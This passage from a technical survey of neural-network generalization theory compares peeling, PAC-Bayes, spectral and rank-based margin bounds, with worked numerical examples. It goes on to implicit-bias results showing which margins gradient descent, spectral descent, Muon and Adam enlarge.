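Golowich and colleagues keep the peeling argument but apply it to a different quantity. For any λ > 0, the average of a random quantity Q is at most (1/λ) ln E[exp(λQ)], by Jensen's inequality. They take Q to be the largest correlation with the coin flips and peel the layers inside the exponential. The step still works, because it holds for any increasing convex function of the length of v, again at a cost of 2. After all the layers have gone,

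n Rad(F) ≤ (1/λ) ln( 2^L E[exp(λ Π_F ‖Σ ε_i x_i‖)] )

The logarithm turns the factor 2^L into an added term, L ln 2/λ. The rest is easy to control, because changing one coin flip changes the length of Σ ε_i x_i by at most 2‖x_i‖, so the length stays close to its average. This part contributes at most Π_F ‖X‖_F + λ Π_F² ‖X‖_F²/2. A small λ makes the depth term large and a large λ makes the last term large. The best compromise gives

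Rad(F) ≤ (√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) Π_F ‖X‖_F/n

where ‖X‖_F/n is at most B/√n. At L = 20 the factor in front is 6.3 instead of a million.

Using a function that grows faster than the exponential might reduce the dependence on depth further, because its inverse would grow more slowly. However, Golowich and colleagues note that the proof must still bound the average of that function at the length of Σ ε_i x_i, which is difficult for anything faster than an exponential.

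Their theorem covers networks with one output and homogeneous activation functions applied to each coordinate, such as ReLU. They state that the argument extends to several outputs followed by a Lipschitz loss, but omit the details.

### Which factors have to stay

The network with one unit per layer also gives a lower bound. Since φ(t) − φ(−t) = t, the class of functions φ(w·x) has at least half the Rademacher complexity of the linear functions w·x. Adding idle units to each layer changes neither the functions nor the Frobenius norms. So at any width, the class of networks constrained only by Π_F has complexity at least of order Π_F B/√n, and the upper bound is larger by a factor of only about √L. For the spectral norm, the upper bound exceeds the corresponding lower bound by the whole correction factor.

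Some correction for width seems unavoidable if a proof caps only the spectral norms. Golowich and colleagues construct a class of networks with layers of width d, capped only in spectral norm, whose complexity is at least of order √d Π_2 B/√n. For networks with more than one layer, their construction needs an activation function that acts on several coordinates at once, so it does not settle the question for ReLU networks.

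They can remove the remaining √L if the ratio Π_F/Π_2 is also bounded. This ratio is the square root of the product of the layers' stable ranks, and each stable rank is at least 1. If the ratio is 10, the stable ranks multiply to 100, so among a hundred layers at least one has a stable rank of 1.05 or less. That layer is close to a rank-one matrix, and replacing it with one hardly changes the network. The input to the later layers then depends on a single number, so the network is a shallower network with one output, followed by a Lipschitz function of one variable, and such functions have small covering numbers.

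The resulting bound replaces √(L/n) with the smaller of √(L/n) and √(ln(Π_F/Π_2))/n^(1/4), up to logarithms. The second expression doesn't depend on depth, but it shrinks slowly as n grows. With n = 50,000 and Π_F/Π_2 = 10, it is smaller only for networks of more than about 500 layers. It also helps only if Π_F stays bounded as depth grows, which Golowich and colleagues call quite restrictive in practice. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, Π_F is at least 2^L.

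### A PAC-Bayes proof that uses both norms

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove a bound close to the spectral one without a covering argument. In their proof, the Frobenius norm measures how far the weights have moved from a prior, and the spectral norm limits how much noise in the weights the network can tolerate.

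The prior and the noise added to the trained weights are the Gaussians of scale σ described earlier. The first lemma states when the bound covers the network without noise. Suppose that at least half of the noise draws change every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Then

test error ≤ (share of training points with margin at most γ) + 4√( (KL + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1) )

The proof keeps only the noise draws that change the difference between any two scores by less than γ/2. If the trained network misclassifies an input, every remaining noisy copy has a margin below γ/2 on that input. If one of these copies has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training point, the trained network has a margin of at most γ on that point. Applying the PAC-Bayes bound to these copies at margin γ/2 therefore also bounds the error of the trained network. Discarding up to half of the draws at most doubles the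 divergence, apart from a small constant.

The second lemma determines how much noise is harmless. Let U_l be the noise in layer l, with a spectral norm of at most ‖W_l‖_2/L. The noise in this layer changes its output by at most ‖U_l‖_2 times the length of its input. As in the covering proof, the layers before and after it contribute the product of their spectral norms. Each layer's own noise raises its norm by a factor of at most 1 + 1/L, and L such factors multiply to less than e. Adding up the layers gives

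‖change in output‖ ≤ e B Π_2 Σ_l ‖U_l‖_2/‖W_l‖_2

Two steps remain. ReLU networks are homogeneous, so we can move scale from one layer to another without changing the function, and the proof gives every layer the same spectral norm β. Let d be the largest width. With probability at least one half, every U_l has a spectral norm of at most σ√(2d ln(4Ld)). Setting the change in output to γ/4 then gives

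σ = γ / ( 42 L B β^(L−1) √(d ln(4Ld)) )

Substituting σ into the divergence, which is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms over 2σ², and writing r_l for the stable rank of layer l, we get

test error ≤ (share of training points with margin at most γ) + C × (B/(γ√n)) × Π_2 L √(d ln(Ld) Σ_l r_l)

apart from a term for the failure probability. The prior must not depend on the trained weights, yet σ depends on β. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore prepare a grid of values of β in advance, which adds only a logarithmic term. Outside a certain range of β the bound holds trivially, so the grid is finite.

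Because the divergence is in units of σ², the Frobenius norms enter the PAC-Bayes bound only through the stable ranks. The peeling bound multiplies Π_2 by the square root of the product of the stable ranks, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound multiplies it by L√d times the square root of their sum.

### A worked comparison

The table gives the factor that multiplies B/(γ√n) in each bound, leaving out the constants and logarithms of the spectral and PAC-Bayes proofs. One network has three of the random Gaussian layers of width 1,000 described earlier, each with a spectral norm of about 2, a Frobenius norm of about 31.6, a stable rank of about 250 and a (2,1) norm of about 1,000. For comparison, the other two networks have layers of rank one and spectral norm 2. All reference matrices are zero.

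| Layers | Spectral complexity | PAC-Bayes form | Peeling bound with √L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 20,800 | 20,800 | 96,000 |
| Rank one, rows of equal length | 1,310 | 1,310 | 24 |
| Rank one, a single non-zero row | 42 | 1,310 | 24 |

For the Gaussian network, the spectral complexity is 8 × 3^(3/2) × 500. The peeling bound is 31.6³ × 3.04, where 3.04 is √(2 ln 2 · 3) + 1. The other two networks have rank-one layers, whose Frobenius and spectral norms are equal, so their peeling bound is 2³ × 3.04.

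Which bound is smaller depends on width and depth as well as rank. For L Gaussian layers of width d, the spectral complexity grows in proportion to d, while the product of Frobenius norms in the peeling bound grows like d^(L/2). With three layers, increasing the width from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the spectral complexity to about 208,000 and the peeling bound to about 3 million. With two layers, both grow in proportion to d, and the peeling bound is about half the spectral complexity. With ten layers of width 1,000, the spectral complexity is about 16 million and the peeling bound is about 5 × 10^15.

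Trained weights are neither purely random nor of rank one, so either bound can be the smaller one. Suppose every layer has the same stable rank and rows of equal length. For three layers of width 1,000, the peeling bound is smaller when the stable rank is below about 54. For ten layers of that width, the threshold is about 3.3. A deep network therefore needs layers close to rank one for the Frobenius product to give the smaller bound.

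The PAC-Bayes form is never smaller than the spectral complexity, and the two are equal in the first two rows of the table. Bartlett and colleagues derive the PAC-Bayes form from their own theorem in two steps. First, the (2,1) norm of a layer is at most √d times its Frobenius norm, with equality when all the layer's rows have the same length. Second, the sum in the correction factor, (Σ c_l^(2/3))^(3/2), is at most L√(Σ c_l²), with equality when all layers have the same ratio c_l. The Gaussian network meets both equality conditions. When a layer's rows differ in length, as in the last row of the table, the PAC-Bayes form is larger.

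Neyshabur and colleagues agree that the spectral bound is always at least as good. They originally compared their PAC-Bayes bound with the one in a preprint by Bartlett and colleagues, which used the sum of the absolute values of all the weights instead of the (2,1) norm. The PAC-Bayes bound is better than that version for dense weights. For the Gaussian network, the preprint's measure is about 520,000, or 25 times the later one.

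At n = 50,000, including the constants reverses the order of the three bounds for the Gaussian network. The spectral theorem multiplies its entry by the factor of about 11,800 described above. The constants in the PAC-Bayes proof come to about 360 for this network, and the peeling bound has a factor of 2 in the margin bound for two classes. With these factors, the peeling bound is about 190,000, the PAC-Bayes bound about 7.6 million and the spectral bound about 250 million, each times B/(γ√n). The PAC-Bayes bound becomes smaller than the peeling bound only at a width of about 3 million, and the spectral bound only beyond 10 billion. The large constants probably reflect slack in the proofs, and a more careful proof could reduce them. For networks of practical size, though, we cannot tell from growth rates alone which published theorem gives the smaller number.

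Neyshabur and colleagues also compare their bound with one based on the VC dimension, which scales as Ld/√n regardless of the weights. In the most favourable case, where BΠ_2/γ is about 1, their bound improves on the VC bound only if the stable rank is well below d/L. A Gaussian layer has a stable rank of about d/4, so at depth three their bound is essentially no better. They conclude that norm-based bounds can beat parameter counting only when the weights have special structure, such as many similar units, reduced rank or rows of zeros.

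### The scaled Frobenius margin

The product of Frobenius norms grows with width even when the network's outputs do not, so it is natural to divide out the growth. The scaled Frobenius margin does this. Rescale every input to length √d_0, and divide the margin by

(‖W_1‖_F/√d_1) × … × (‖W_L‖_F/√d_L)

The number ‖W_l‖_F/√d_l is the root-mean-square length of the rows of layer l, so it measures the weights coming into a typical unit.

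In the Gaussian example every row has length about 1, so the whole product is about 1. The inputs have coordinates of typical size 1, and the first layer preserves this. Each of the two ReLUs halves the mean square, so the outputs have a mean square of about 1/4 and a typical size of 0.5. The scaled Frobenius margin of the random network is therefore of order one at any width.

None of the bounds described so far shrinks to this scale. For inputs of length B, the scaled Frobenius margin is

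(γ/(B Π_F)) × √(d_0 × d_1 × … × d_L)

and the theorems contain only the first factor. Take three layers again, with width 1,000 everywhere except for a single output. The square root is then about 31,600. With a scaled margin of 0.5 and n = 50,000, the main term of the peeling bound for two classes is about 1,700, while one over the scaled margin times √n is 0.009. Only the second number would say anything about an error rate, and no theorem here supports it.

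No proof that relies on the scaled margin alone can close this gap. Suppose 500 random Gaussian inputs, each with 1,000 coordinates and length about √1,000, are given random labels of ±1. Some weight vector w of length about 1 satisfies w·x = y on all of them. A three-layer ReLU network can compute w·x with two units per hidden layer, as in the lower bound for spectral norms. Each layer has a Frobenius norm of √2, whatever the network's width, because all the other weights are zero. With two hidden layers of width 1,000, the scaled Frobenius margin is 1,000/2.83, or about 350, on every training point. This network has memorised random labels and gets half of all new inputs wrong, yet its scaled margin is hundreds of times that of the random network. Adding units with zero weights increases the scaled margin without limit.

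A uniform bound proportional to 1/(γ√n), where γ is the scaled margin, would therefore be false, whatever its constant. If the scaled Frobenius margin predicts test error, the explanation must involve something besides the size of the class, such as which networks training tends to find or a prior over functions.

For the Gaussian network with 1,000 outputs at a scaled margin of 0.5, the PAC-Bayes proof sets σ to about one hundred-thousandth of the size of a typical weight. A rough calculation suggests that on any one typical input the network would tolerate noise of a few per cent of a typical weight's size. The proof uses such a conservative σ because it has to cover an input that every layer stretches as much as it can.

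### Bounds between the two norms

The Frobenius and spectral norms are both Schatten norms. The Schatten p-norm of a matrix with singular values s_1, s_2, … is (Σ s_i^p)^(1/p). It is the Frobenius norm at p = 2 and tends to the spectral norm as p grows. As p falls towards zero, Σ s_i^p tends to the rank. Several recent bounds use Schatten norms, or mix norms in other ways, to adapt to the weights.

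Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, use the Frobenius norm only for the first layer and spectral norms for the rest. Their bound doesn't depend on width, depth or any other norm. A matrix with a small Frobenius norm is close to one of low rank, so the network behaves almost like a Lipschitz function of a few variables. However, the bound requires exponentially many examples. Let t be the first layer's Frobenius norm times the product of the other layers' spectral norms, for inputs of length at most 1. The theorem brings the complexity down to a when the number of examples n is at least (t/a)^(c t²/a²) for some constant c, which is 10^(100c) when t = 1 and a = 0.1.

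Magen and Shamir also find that the Frobenius norm is a poor measure of distance from a non-zero reference matrix. Bartlett and colleagues could subtract such a matrix while barely loosening their bound, because they measure the difference in the (2,1) norm. Magen and Shamir consider functions that apply a matrix within Frobenius distance 1 of a fixed matrix W_0, which has a small spectral norm, and then a fixed Lipschitz function. For any number of points, there are dimensions and a W_0 for which this class produces every pattern of labels with a fixed margin.

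In their construction, W_0 encodes which input is present, and the added matrix encodes the full list of labels. The function, which is more elaborate than ReLU, then looks up the right label. For one hidden layer with a smooth activation applied to each coordinate, however, they prove a bound that does not depend on width. The bound does depend on the spectral norm of W_0, and they show that this dependence is necessary.

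*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) builds on the observation that gradient-based training of deep networks tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank. Deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, suggest why. When a matrix with singular values s_i is written as a product of L factors, the smallest possible sum of the factors' squared Frobenius norms is L Σ s_i^(2/L). At L = 2, a singular value of 0.01 adds 1% as much to this sum as a singular value of 1, but at L = 10 it adds about 40% as much. In a deep linear network, a penalty on squared weights therefore favours removing small singular values altogether.

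Bounds that use the product of Frobenius norms do not take good advantage of low rank. Ledent and colleagues point out that if each of the L layers has r singular values equal to 1 and the rest zero, the number of examples such a bound requires grows like r^L, which is ten billion for rank 10 and ten layers.

They instead split each weight matrix at a threshold. The part with large singular values has low rank, so they count its parameters. The part with small singular values has a small Frobenius norm, so a norm-based cover handles it. Lowering the threshold moves singular values into the first part, and the best threshold balances the two costs. With zero reference matrices and the same p in each layer, the main term of their bound is, up to logarithms,

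√(L/n) × √( Σ_l (L B Π_2/γ)^(2p/(p+2)) × q_l^(2/(p+2)) × (d_l + d_(l−1))^(1 + p/(p+2)) )

Here q_l is the sum of (s_i/‖W_l‖_2)^p over the singular values s_i of layer l. It equals the rank at p = 0 and the stable rank at p = 2. The bound holds for every p between 0 and 2 at once, and p can differ between layers, so one can choose the best values after training.

At p = 0 the bound depends on the norms and the margin only through logarithms, and each layer contributes its rank times its dimensions. For the Gaussian network the square roots then come to about 4,200/√n at any margin, before counting logarithms. The spectral complexity gives about 1.3 million/√n at a margin typical of that network, B/63, so the figure at p = 0 is about 300 times smaller. It would still take 18 million training examples to bring that figure down to 1. For rank-one layers, the figure at p = 0 is about 134/√n.

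The ratio BΠ_2/γ appears to the power 1/2 at p = 2, compared with 1 in the spectral bound. Ledent and colleagues note that their result does not reduce to the spectral bound at p = 2, because some dependence on the layer dimensions always remains. They also find that zero reference matrices usually suit their bound better than the initial weights, because a matrix close to its random starting point differs from it by a small matrix, but not usually one of low rank. They refine the bound by replacing the spectral norms of the layers before layer l with the length of the longest hidden vector measured on the training data, using the technique of Wei and Ma.

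Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, extend the threshold argument to transformers. Each transformer block combines information from different positions in a text (attention) and then transforms each position separately (the feedforward part). They analyse a simplified version with one attention head and no residual connections. Earlier norm-based bounds for transformers contain a factor C^L, where C depends on the layers' spectral norms. The new bound replaces this with C^(Lp/(p+2)), which is C^(L/2) at p = 2 and 1 at p = 0. For matrices of size N and rank r, the leading term at p = 0 is √(rLN/n).

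They computed the leading factors of their bound and of an earlier one by Edelman and colleagues on BERT Miniatures, a set of released language models of varying depth and width. The new factor grew more slowly with both depth and width. For every model, the best choice was p = 0 in every matrix, partly because the models' design limits the attention matrices to rank 64. The singular values of the feedforward matrices decay more slowly, but a positive p still made the factor larger overall.

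The experiment therefore supports bounds based on rank but gives no example where an intermediate norm was useful, although Sakai and Imaizumi construct an artificial one. They think the absolute values of their bounds are probably vacuous. The models were also released without the training losses needed to measure a generalisation gap, so the experiment compares only how the factors grow.

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* modifies the proof of Neyshabur and colleagues at a different point. That proof adds the same amount of noise to every weight, although some weights affect the output much more than others. The newer proof introduces a sensitivity matrix A such that noise u changes the output by at most ‖Au‖. It then sets the noise covariance to minimise an upper bound on the divergence, which puts less noise in the sensitive directions and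 more in the others.

Different choices of A keep the quantity Π_2² Σ_l r_l from the 2017 bound but change its multiplier. For fully connected networks, the 2017 multiplier is L²d ln(Ld). A low-rank A reduces it to L²K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes and width 1,000, this makes the bound at least ten times smaller. Other choices of A suit convolutional networks, in which many connections share the same weights.

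The smaller multipliers are valid only for networks whose response to noise has the assumed structure. For other networks, the paper uses a diagonal A. The Jacobian of a fully connected ReLU network changes from input to input, so one low-rank matrix may not describe its sensitivity everywhere. With a diagonal A the multiplier is L²d², which makes the bound looser than the 2017 one by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms. For the Gaussian network, the coefficient of B/(γ√n) rises from 20,800 to about 660,000.

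## Proofs about which margin training enlarges

The bounds in the last two sections apply to whatever weights training produces, and they are small only if those weights have a large normalised margin. The usual training loss has no term for this margin. But theorists have proved that several training algorithms enlarge a normalised margin once the classifier fits all its training data, and that the norm in this margin depends on the algorithm. They call a preference that comes from the algorithm rather than the loss an implicit bias.

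### Gradient descent on a linear classifier

Logistic regression fits a linear classifier f(x) = w·x by minimising the sum of ln(1 + exp(−y_i w·x_i)) over the training points. If some w classifies every point correctly, doubling it lowers the loss, so no finite w is optimal. Under gradient descent, the norm of w therefore grows without bound, and only its direction can converge.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it settles on the max-margin direction. For any linearly separable data, any starting point and any small enough constant step size, the weights after t steps are

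w(t) = ŵ ln t + r(t)

Here ŵ is the support vector machine solution, the shortest vector that gives every training point a margin of at least 1. The remainder r(t) grows no faster than ln ln t. The length of w is also its Frobenius norm, so ŵ points in the Frobenius max-margin direction.

The result depends on the exponential tail of the loss. For large margins, the gradient weights each training point by about exp(−margin). As w grows, the points with the smallest margin come to dominate the gradient, and w becomes a combination of these points with non-negative coefficients. This condition identifies the support vector machine solution.

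The normalised margin approaches its maximum very slowly. After t steps, the gap between them shrinks only like 1/ln t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the gap. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why further training can improve a classifier whose training error is already zero.

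With more input coordinates than training points, infinitely many directions typically separate the data, and some of them generalise badly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) combines the theorem with a margin bound to explain why gradient descent avoids the bad ones. The argument works only if the largest possible margin is large. The theorem also holds for random labels, but in the earlier example of 500 random inputs with random labels, the main term of the linear bound is above 2 even for the max-margin w.

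### Homogeneous networks

Write θ for all the weights of a network together and ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares, which is the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms. If the network is homogeneous, γ/‖θ‖^L does not change when all the weights are rescaled, where γ is the smallest margin on the training set. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied how this quantity changes during training. For the exponential loss, Σ exp(−y_i f(x_i)), they replace γ by a smooth approximation:

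smoothed margin = ln(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L

The numerator is at most γ and falls short of it by no more than ln n, which becomes negligible as the weights grow. Once the loss is below 1, which implies that the network classifies every training point correctly, the smoothed margin never decreases, the loss tends to zero, and ‖θ‖ grows like (ln t)^(1/L). The theorem covers ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With ordinary steps, the network must be a smooth function of its weights. Lyu and Li extend the results to the logistic and cross-entropy losses.

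This margin is closely related to the one in the peeling bound, γ/Π_F. Under gradient flow, the squared Frobenius norms of all layers of a ReLU network without biases grow at the same rate, because the output is proportional to the weights of each layer. As the norms grow without limit, the ratios between them approach 1, and γ/Π_F approaches L^(L/2) times γ/‖θ‖^L. For a fixed architecture, the scaled Frobenius margin differs from γ/Π_F only by a constant factor, so gradient descent on the exponential loss tends to enlarge it too.

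The theorem about where training ends up is weaker than the linear one. Lyu and Li prove that any limit of the direction θ/‖θ‖ is a stationary point, or KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker), of the problem

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point

At a stationary point, no small change in the weights shortens θ to first order while keeping all margins at 1 or more. For a linear classifier, the only such point is the one that maximises the normalised margin. Lyu and Li show that for a deep network, in the smooth case, the limit solves a support vector machine problem whose features are the gradients of the network at that limit. The network has different gradients at other weights, which may therefore reach a larger margin.

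*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that, even in very simple networks, gradient flow can converge to a stationary point that is not even a local maximum of the margin. In ReLU networks of depth two, this happens with constant probability under reasonable random initialisation. However, in linear networks, the limit maximises the margin over each layer separately, with the other layers held fixed. In ReLU networks, the limit does so locally if no unit receives an input of exactly zero. Therefore, no theorem guarantees that training reaches a margin close to the largest possible.

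Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on MNIST to measure this growth. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin kept rising after the network fit the data, but it was only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Ordinary training stops at a much higher loss, so it may leave a network far from the limit that the theorem describes.

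### Weak regularisation

An explicit penalty on the weights gives a stronger guarantee. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters*, add λ‖θ‖² to the logistic loss of a homogeneous network. They prove that as λ tends to zero, the normalised margin of the global minimum tends to the largest that the architecture allows. For small λ, the objective is roughly

exp(−‖θ‖^L × normalised margin) + λ‖θ‖²

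Weights of the same length have the same penalty, and among them the direction with the largest normalised margin has the smallest loss. The theorem holds for any depth and width, but it assumes that training finds the global minimum, which is hard to guarantee for a finite network. For two-layer networks of infinite width, Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent gets close to the minimum in a polynomial number of steps, although their proof needs a smoother activation function than ReLU.

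Together with the peeling bound of Golowich and colleagues, the theorem bounds the test error at this minimum. The main term is of order

B / (γ* L^((L−1)/2) √n)

where γ* is the largest possible value of γ/‖θ‖^L. Adding units to a layer cannot lower γ*, because the extra weights can be zero. The bound therefore never gets worse as the network gets wider.

Wei and colleagues also construct a task on which the penalty provably matters. Each input has d coordinates. The first two are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when the label is +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) when it is −1. The remaining d − 2 are random signs independent of the label. Four ReLU units can compute |x_1| − |x_2|, which has a margin of 1 on every input. The two weight matrices each have a Frobenius norm of 2, so Π_F = 4 for any d, and every input has length √(d − 1). The margin bound is therefore of order √(d/n), and a number of examples proportional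 to d is enough for a low test error.

Wei and colleagues compare the regularised network with the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the network's gradients at those inputs, averaged over random weights. Very wide networks with large initial weights and no penalty behave approximately like linear classifiers with these gradients as fixed features. Wei and colleagues prove that with up to d² training examples, every classifier built from this kernel and the training points has a test error above some positive constant, with probability at least 1 − d⁻⁵. At d = 1,000, the regularised network needs some multiple of a thousand examples, whereas a million are not enough to bring the kernel classifiers' error below that constant.

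The kernel fails because it spreads its weight over infinitely many random features and cannot concentrate on the two informative coordinates, so it fits the training labels with the noise coordinates. Wei and colleagues bound the kernel classifier's error from below directly, because a margin bound can be loose and a small margin would not prove that the error is large. The larger margin does go with a better learned function in this task, but they designed the task for that purpose.

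### Steepest descent in other norms

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given Euclidean length. If we measure the length of a step in another norm, the best step changes. With the largest absolute entry as the norm, the best step is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the signs of the gradient. With the sum of absolute values, it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. With the spectral norm, it is spectral descent, which keeps the singular directions of the gradient matrix but makes all its non-zero singular values equal. If the gradient is diag(2, 1), gradient descent changes the first diagonal entry twice as fast as the second, while spectral descent changes both at the same rate.

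*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) showed that, for linear classifiers, steepest descent in a norm converges to the separator with the largest margin in that norm. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended both theorems of Lyu and Li to steepest descent in any norm on homogeneous networks, including ReLU networks.

Their proof that the margin rises uses the chosen norm of the weights, N(θ), and the speed v at which the weights move, measured in the same norm. The smoothed margin is now ln(1/loss)/N(θ)^L, and its logarithm is ln ln(1/loss) − L ln N(θ).

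Steepest descent with infinitely small steps lowers the loss at the rate v², so the first term grows at the rate v²/(loss × ln(1/loss)). The norm grows no faster than v, so the second term, L ln N(θ), grows at a rate of at most L v/N(θ). To compare the two, take the inner product of θ with the negative gradient of the loss. Because the network is homogeneous, this equals L Σ m_i exp(−m_i), where m_i is the margin of point i, and it is at least L × loss × ln(1/loss). It is also at most N(θ) v, because v equals the gradient's size in the dual norm, the largest inner product of the gradient with any vector of norm 1. Hence

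v²/(loss × ln(1/loss)) ≥ L v/N(θ)

and the smoothed margin never falls. The argument works only for the norm that defines the step, so margins in other norms may fall.

For a network with several layers, let N(θ) be the largest spectral norm of any layer. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive factor and dividing another by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged, so the largest margin in this norm equals the largest value of γ/Π_2. Spectral descent therefore favours a large margin relative to the product of spectral norms, just as gradient descent does for the product of Frobenius norms. Spectral descent does not directly control the correction factor in the spectral complexity S, which can grow when a layer's singular values become more equal.

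### Muon with exact orthogonalisation

Jordan and colleagues introduced the optimiser Muon in 2024, and developers use it to train large language models. It approximates spectral descent. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix G, which has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ. In its ideal form, it replaces G with UVᵀ, a step called exact orthogonalisation, and then subtracts a multiple of UVᵀ from the weights.

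*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that spectral descent on a linear multiclass classifier converges to the largest margin in the spectral norm. The gap to the maximum shrinks like 1/√t, much faster than the 1/ln t of ordinary gradient descent, because normalised steps do not shrink with the gradient. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) reports that the work of Fan and colleagues also covers Muon with exact orthogonalisation.

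Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the result to networks. If Muon with exact orthogonalisation trains every weight matrix, the limiting direction is a stationary point of the margin problem in which N(θ) is the largest spectral norm of any layer. The proof shows that as the learning rate decays, the averaged gradient comes to match the current one, so Muon behaves increasingly like spectral descent. For Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, N(θ) is the largest absolute weight.

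Gronich and Vardi assume that the direction of the weights converges and that its margin is positive. They also need smooth activations, such as the square of ReLU. Their argument extends to ReLU if the sign of every unit's input eventually stops changing, but this condition seemed to fail in their experiments with ReLU networks.

In those experiments, they trained two-layer networks to tell even digits from odd ones on 2,048 MNIST images until the loss fell to 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest margin relative to ‖θ‖, Muon the largest relative to the spectral norms, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest relative to the largest weight. The order was the same for ReLU and squared ReLU. The optimiser thus affected the margins of these small networks as the theory predicts, even where the proofs do not apply.

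### Muon as implemented

Computing UVᵀ exactly is expensive for large matrices, so the standard implementation approximates it. It first divides G by ‖G‖_F + ε, where the stabiliser ε = 10⁻⁷ prevents division by zero. It then applies the Newton–Schulz polynomial

p(s) = 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

five times to the singular values, which pushes most of them towards 1. This needs only matrix multiplications.

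Wu and colleagues prove that these two shortcuts change the limit. With any fixed number of Newton–Schulz steps and any fixed positive ε, Muon on linearly separable data converges to the Frobenius max-margin direction, as gradient descent does. As the classifier fits the data, the gradient G tends to zero. Once its norm is much smaller than ε, dividing by ‖G‖_F + ε is almost the same as dividing by ε, and the singular values entering the polynomial are all tiny. The polynomial is almost linear near zero, so the update is a constant multiple of G plus an error of order ‖G‖_F². These errors have a finite sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of those of gradient descent. Both grow like ln t, so they have the same limiting direction.

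They illustrate the competing limits with a single training example, A = diag(2, 1), and the linear score 2W_11 + W_22 for a 2 × 2 weight matrix W. The Frobenius solution, the W with the smallest Frobenius norm among those with a score of at least 1, is diag(2, 1)/5. Its score is (4 + 1)/5 = 1 and its Frobenius norm is √5/5, so its normalised margin is √5 ≈ 2.24. The spectral solution is the identity matrix divided by 3. Its score is (2 + 1)/3 = 1 and its spectral norm is 1/3, so its normalised margin is 3. The table gives both margins for each direction, including the one that five Newton–Schulz steps produce from zero initial weights when ε = 0.

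| Direction of W | W_11/W_22 | Margin over Frobenius norm | Margin over spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius solution | 2 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Spectral solution | 1 | 2.12 | 3.00 |
| Five steps, ε = 0 | 0.62 | 1.90 | 2.24 |

The two columns divide by different norms, so the 3 is not evidence that the spectral solution is the better classifier. The first two classifiers disagree on some inputs. For example, the Frobenius solution gives diag(1, −1.5) a positive score and the spectral solution gives it a negative score. Which of them is right depends on the labels of new examples, which can't be inferred from the margins of one training example.

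In the last row, five steps overshoot instead of orthogonalising exactly, so the singular value that started smaller ends up larger. In this example, Muon without a stabiliser keeps this direction throughout training and reaches neither maximum. With a positive ε, it starts near this direction and later drifts to the Frobenius direction. In the simulations of Wu and colleagues, the drift began earlier for larger ε.

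With the default settings, the drift would come very late. The polynomial applied five times has a slope of about 485 at zero, so the update is roughly linear only when ‖G‖_F is below about ε/485, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Language models do not come close to fitting their training text well enough for that. The theorem also requires very small steps, at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the logistic loss, the default settings and an input of Frobenius norm 1. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The result concerns full-batch training of linear classifiers, and Wu and colleagues leave random batches and nonlinear networks to future work.

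They also recover the spectral limit by letting the number of Newton–Schulz steps grow with the logarithm of training time. This result assumes the simpler polynomial (3s − s³)/2, the exponential loss and a decaying step size. Their schedule reaches 63 steps after 300,000 updates, compared with the usual five. They do not know whether any such schedule works for the standard polynomial with a fixed ε.

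Adam has a similar stabiliser and changes behaviour in a similar way. Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish two MNIST digits. After fitting the data, Adam first raised the margin relative to the largest weight, as sign descent does. Later it lowered this margin and slowly began to raise the margin relative to ‖θ‖. This second phase appeared only once the loss was below about 10⁻⁷, long after test accuracy had stopped changing. They conclude that the margin sign descent raises describes a typical run of Adam better than the margin Adam raises in the limit.

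### Larger margins without lower test error

None of these theorems is about test error, and a larger margin in the optimiser's own norm need not reduce it. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this by labelling random inputs with a small, sparse ReLU network and training wider networks on them with different optimisers. They expected coordinate descent to generalise best because it favours sparse weights. More of its runs did generalise well, but these were not always the runs with the largest margins in its norm.

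They also switched from gradient descent to coordinate descent as soon as the network had fit every training point. This improved test accuracy only slightly, and much less than using coordinate descent from the start. The choice of optimiser mattered mainly before the network fit the data, whereas the margin theorems apply only afterwards.

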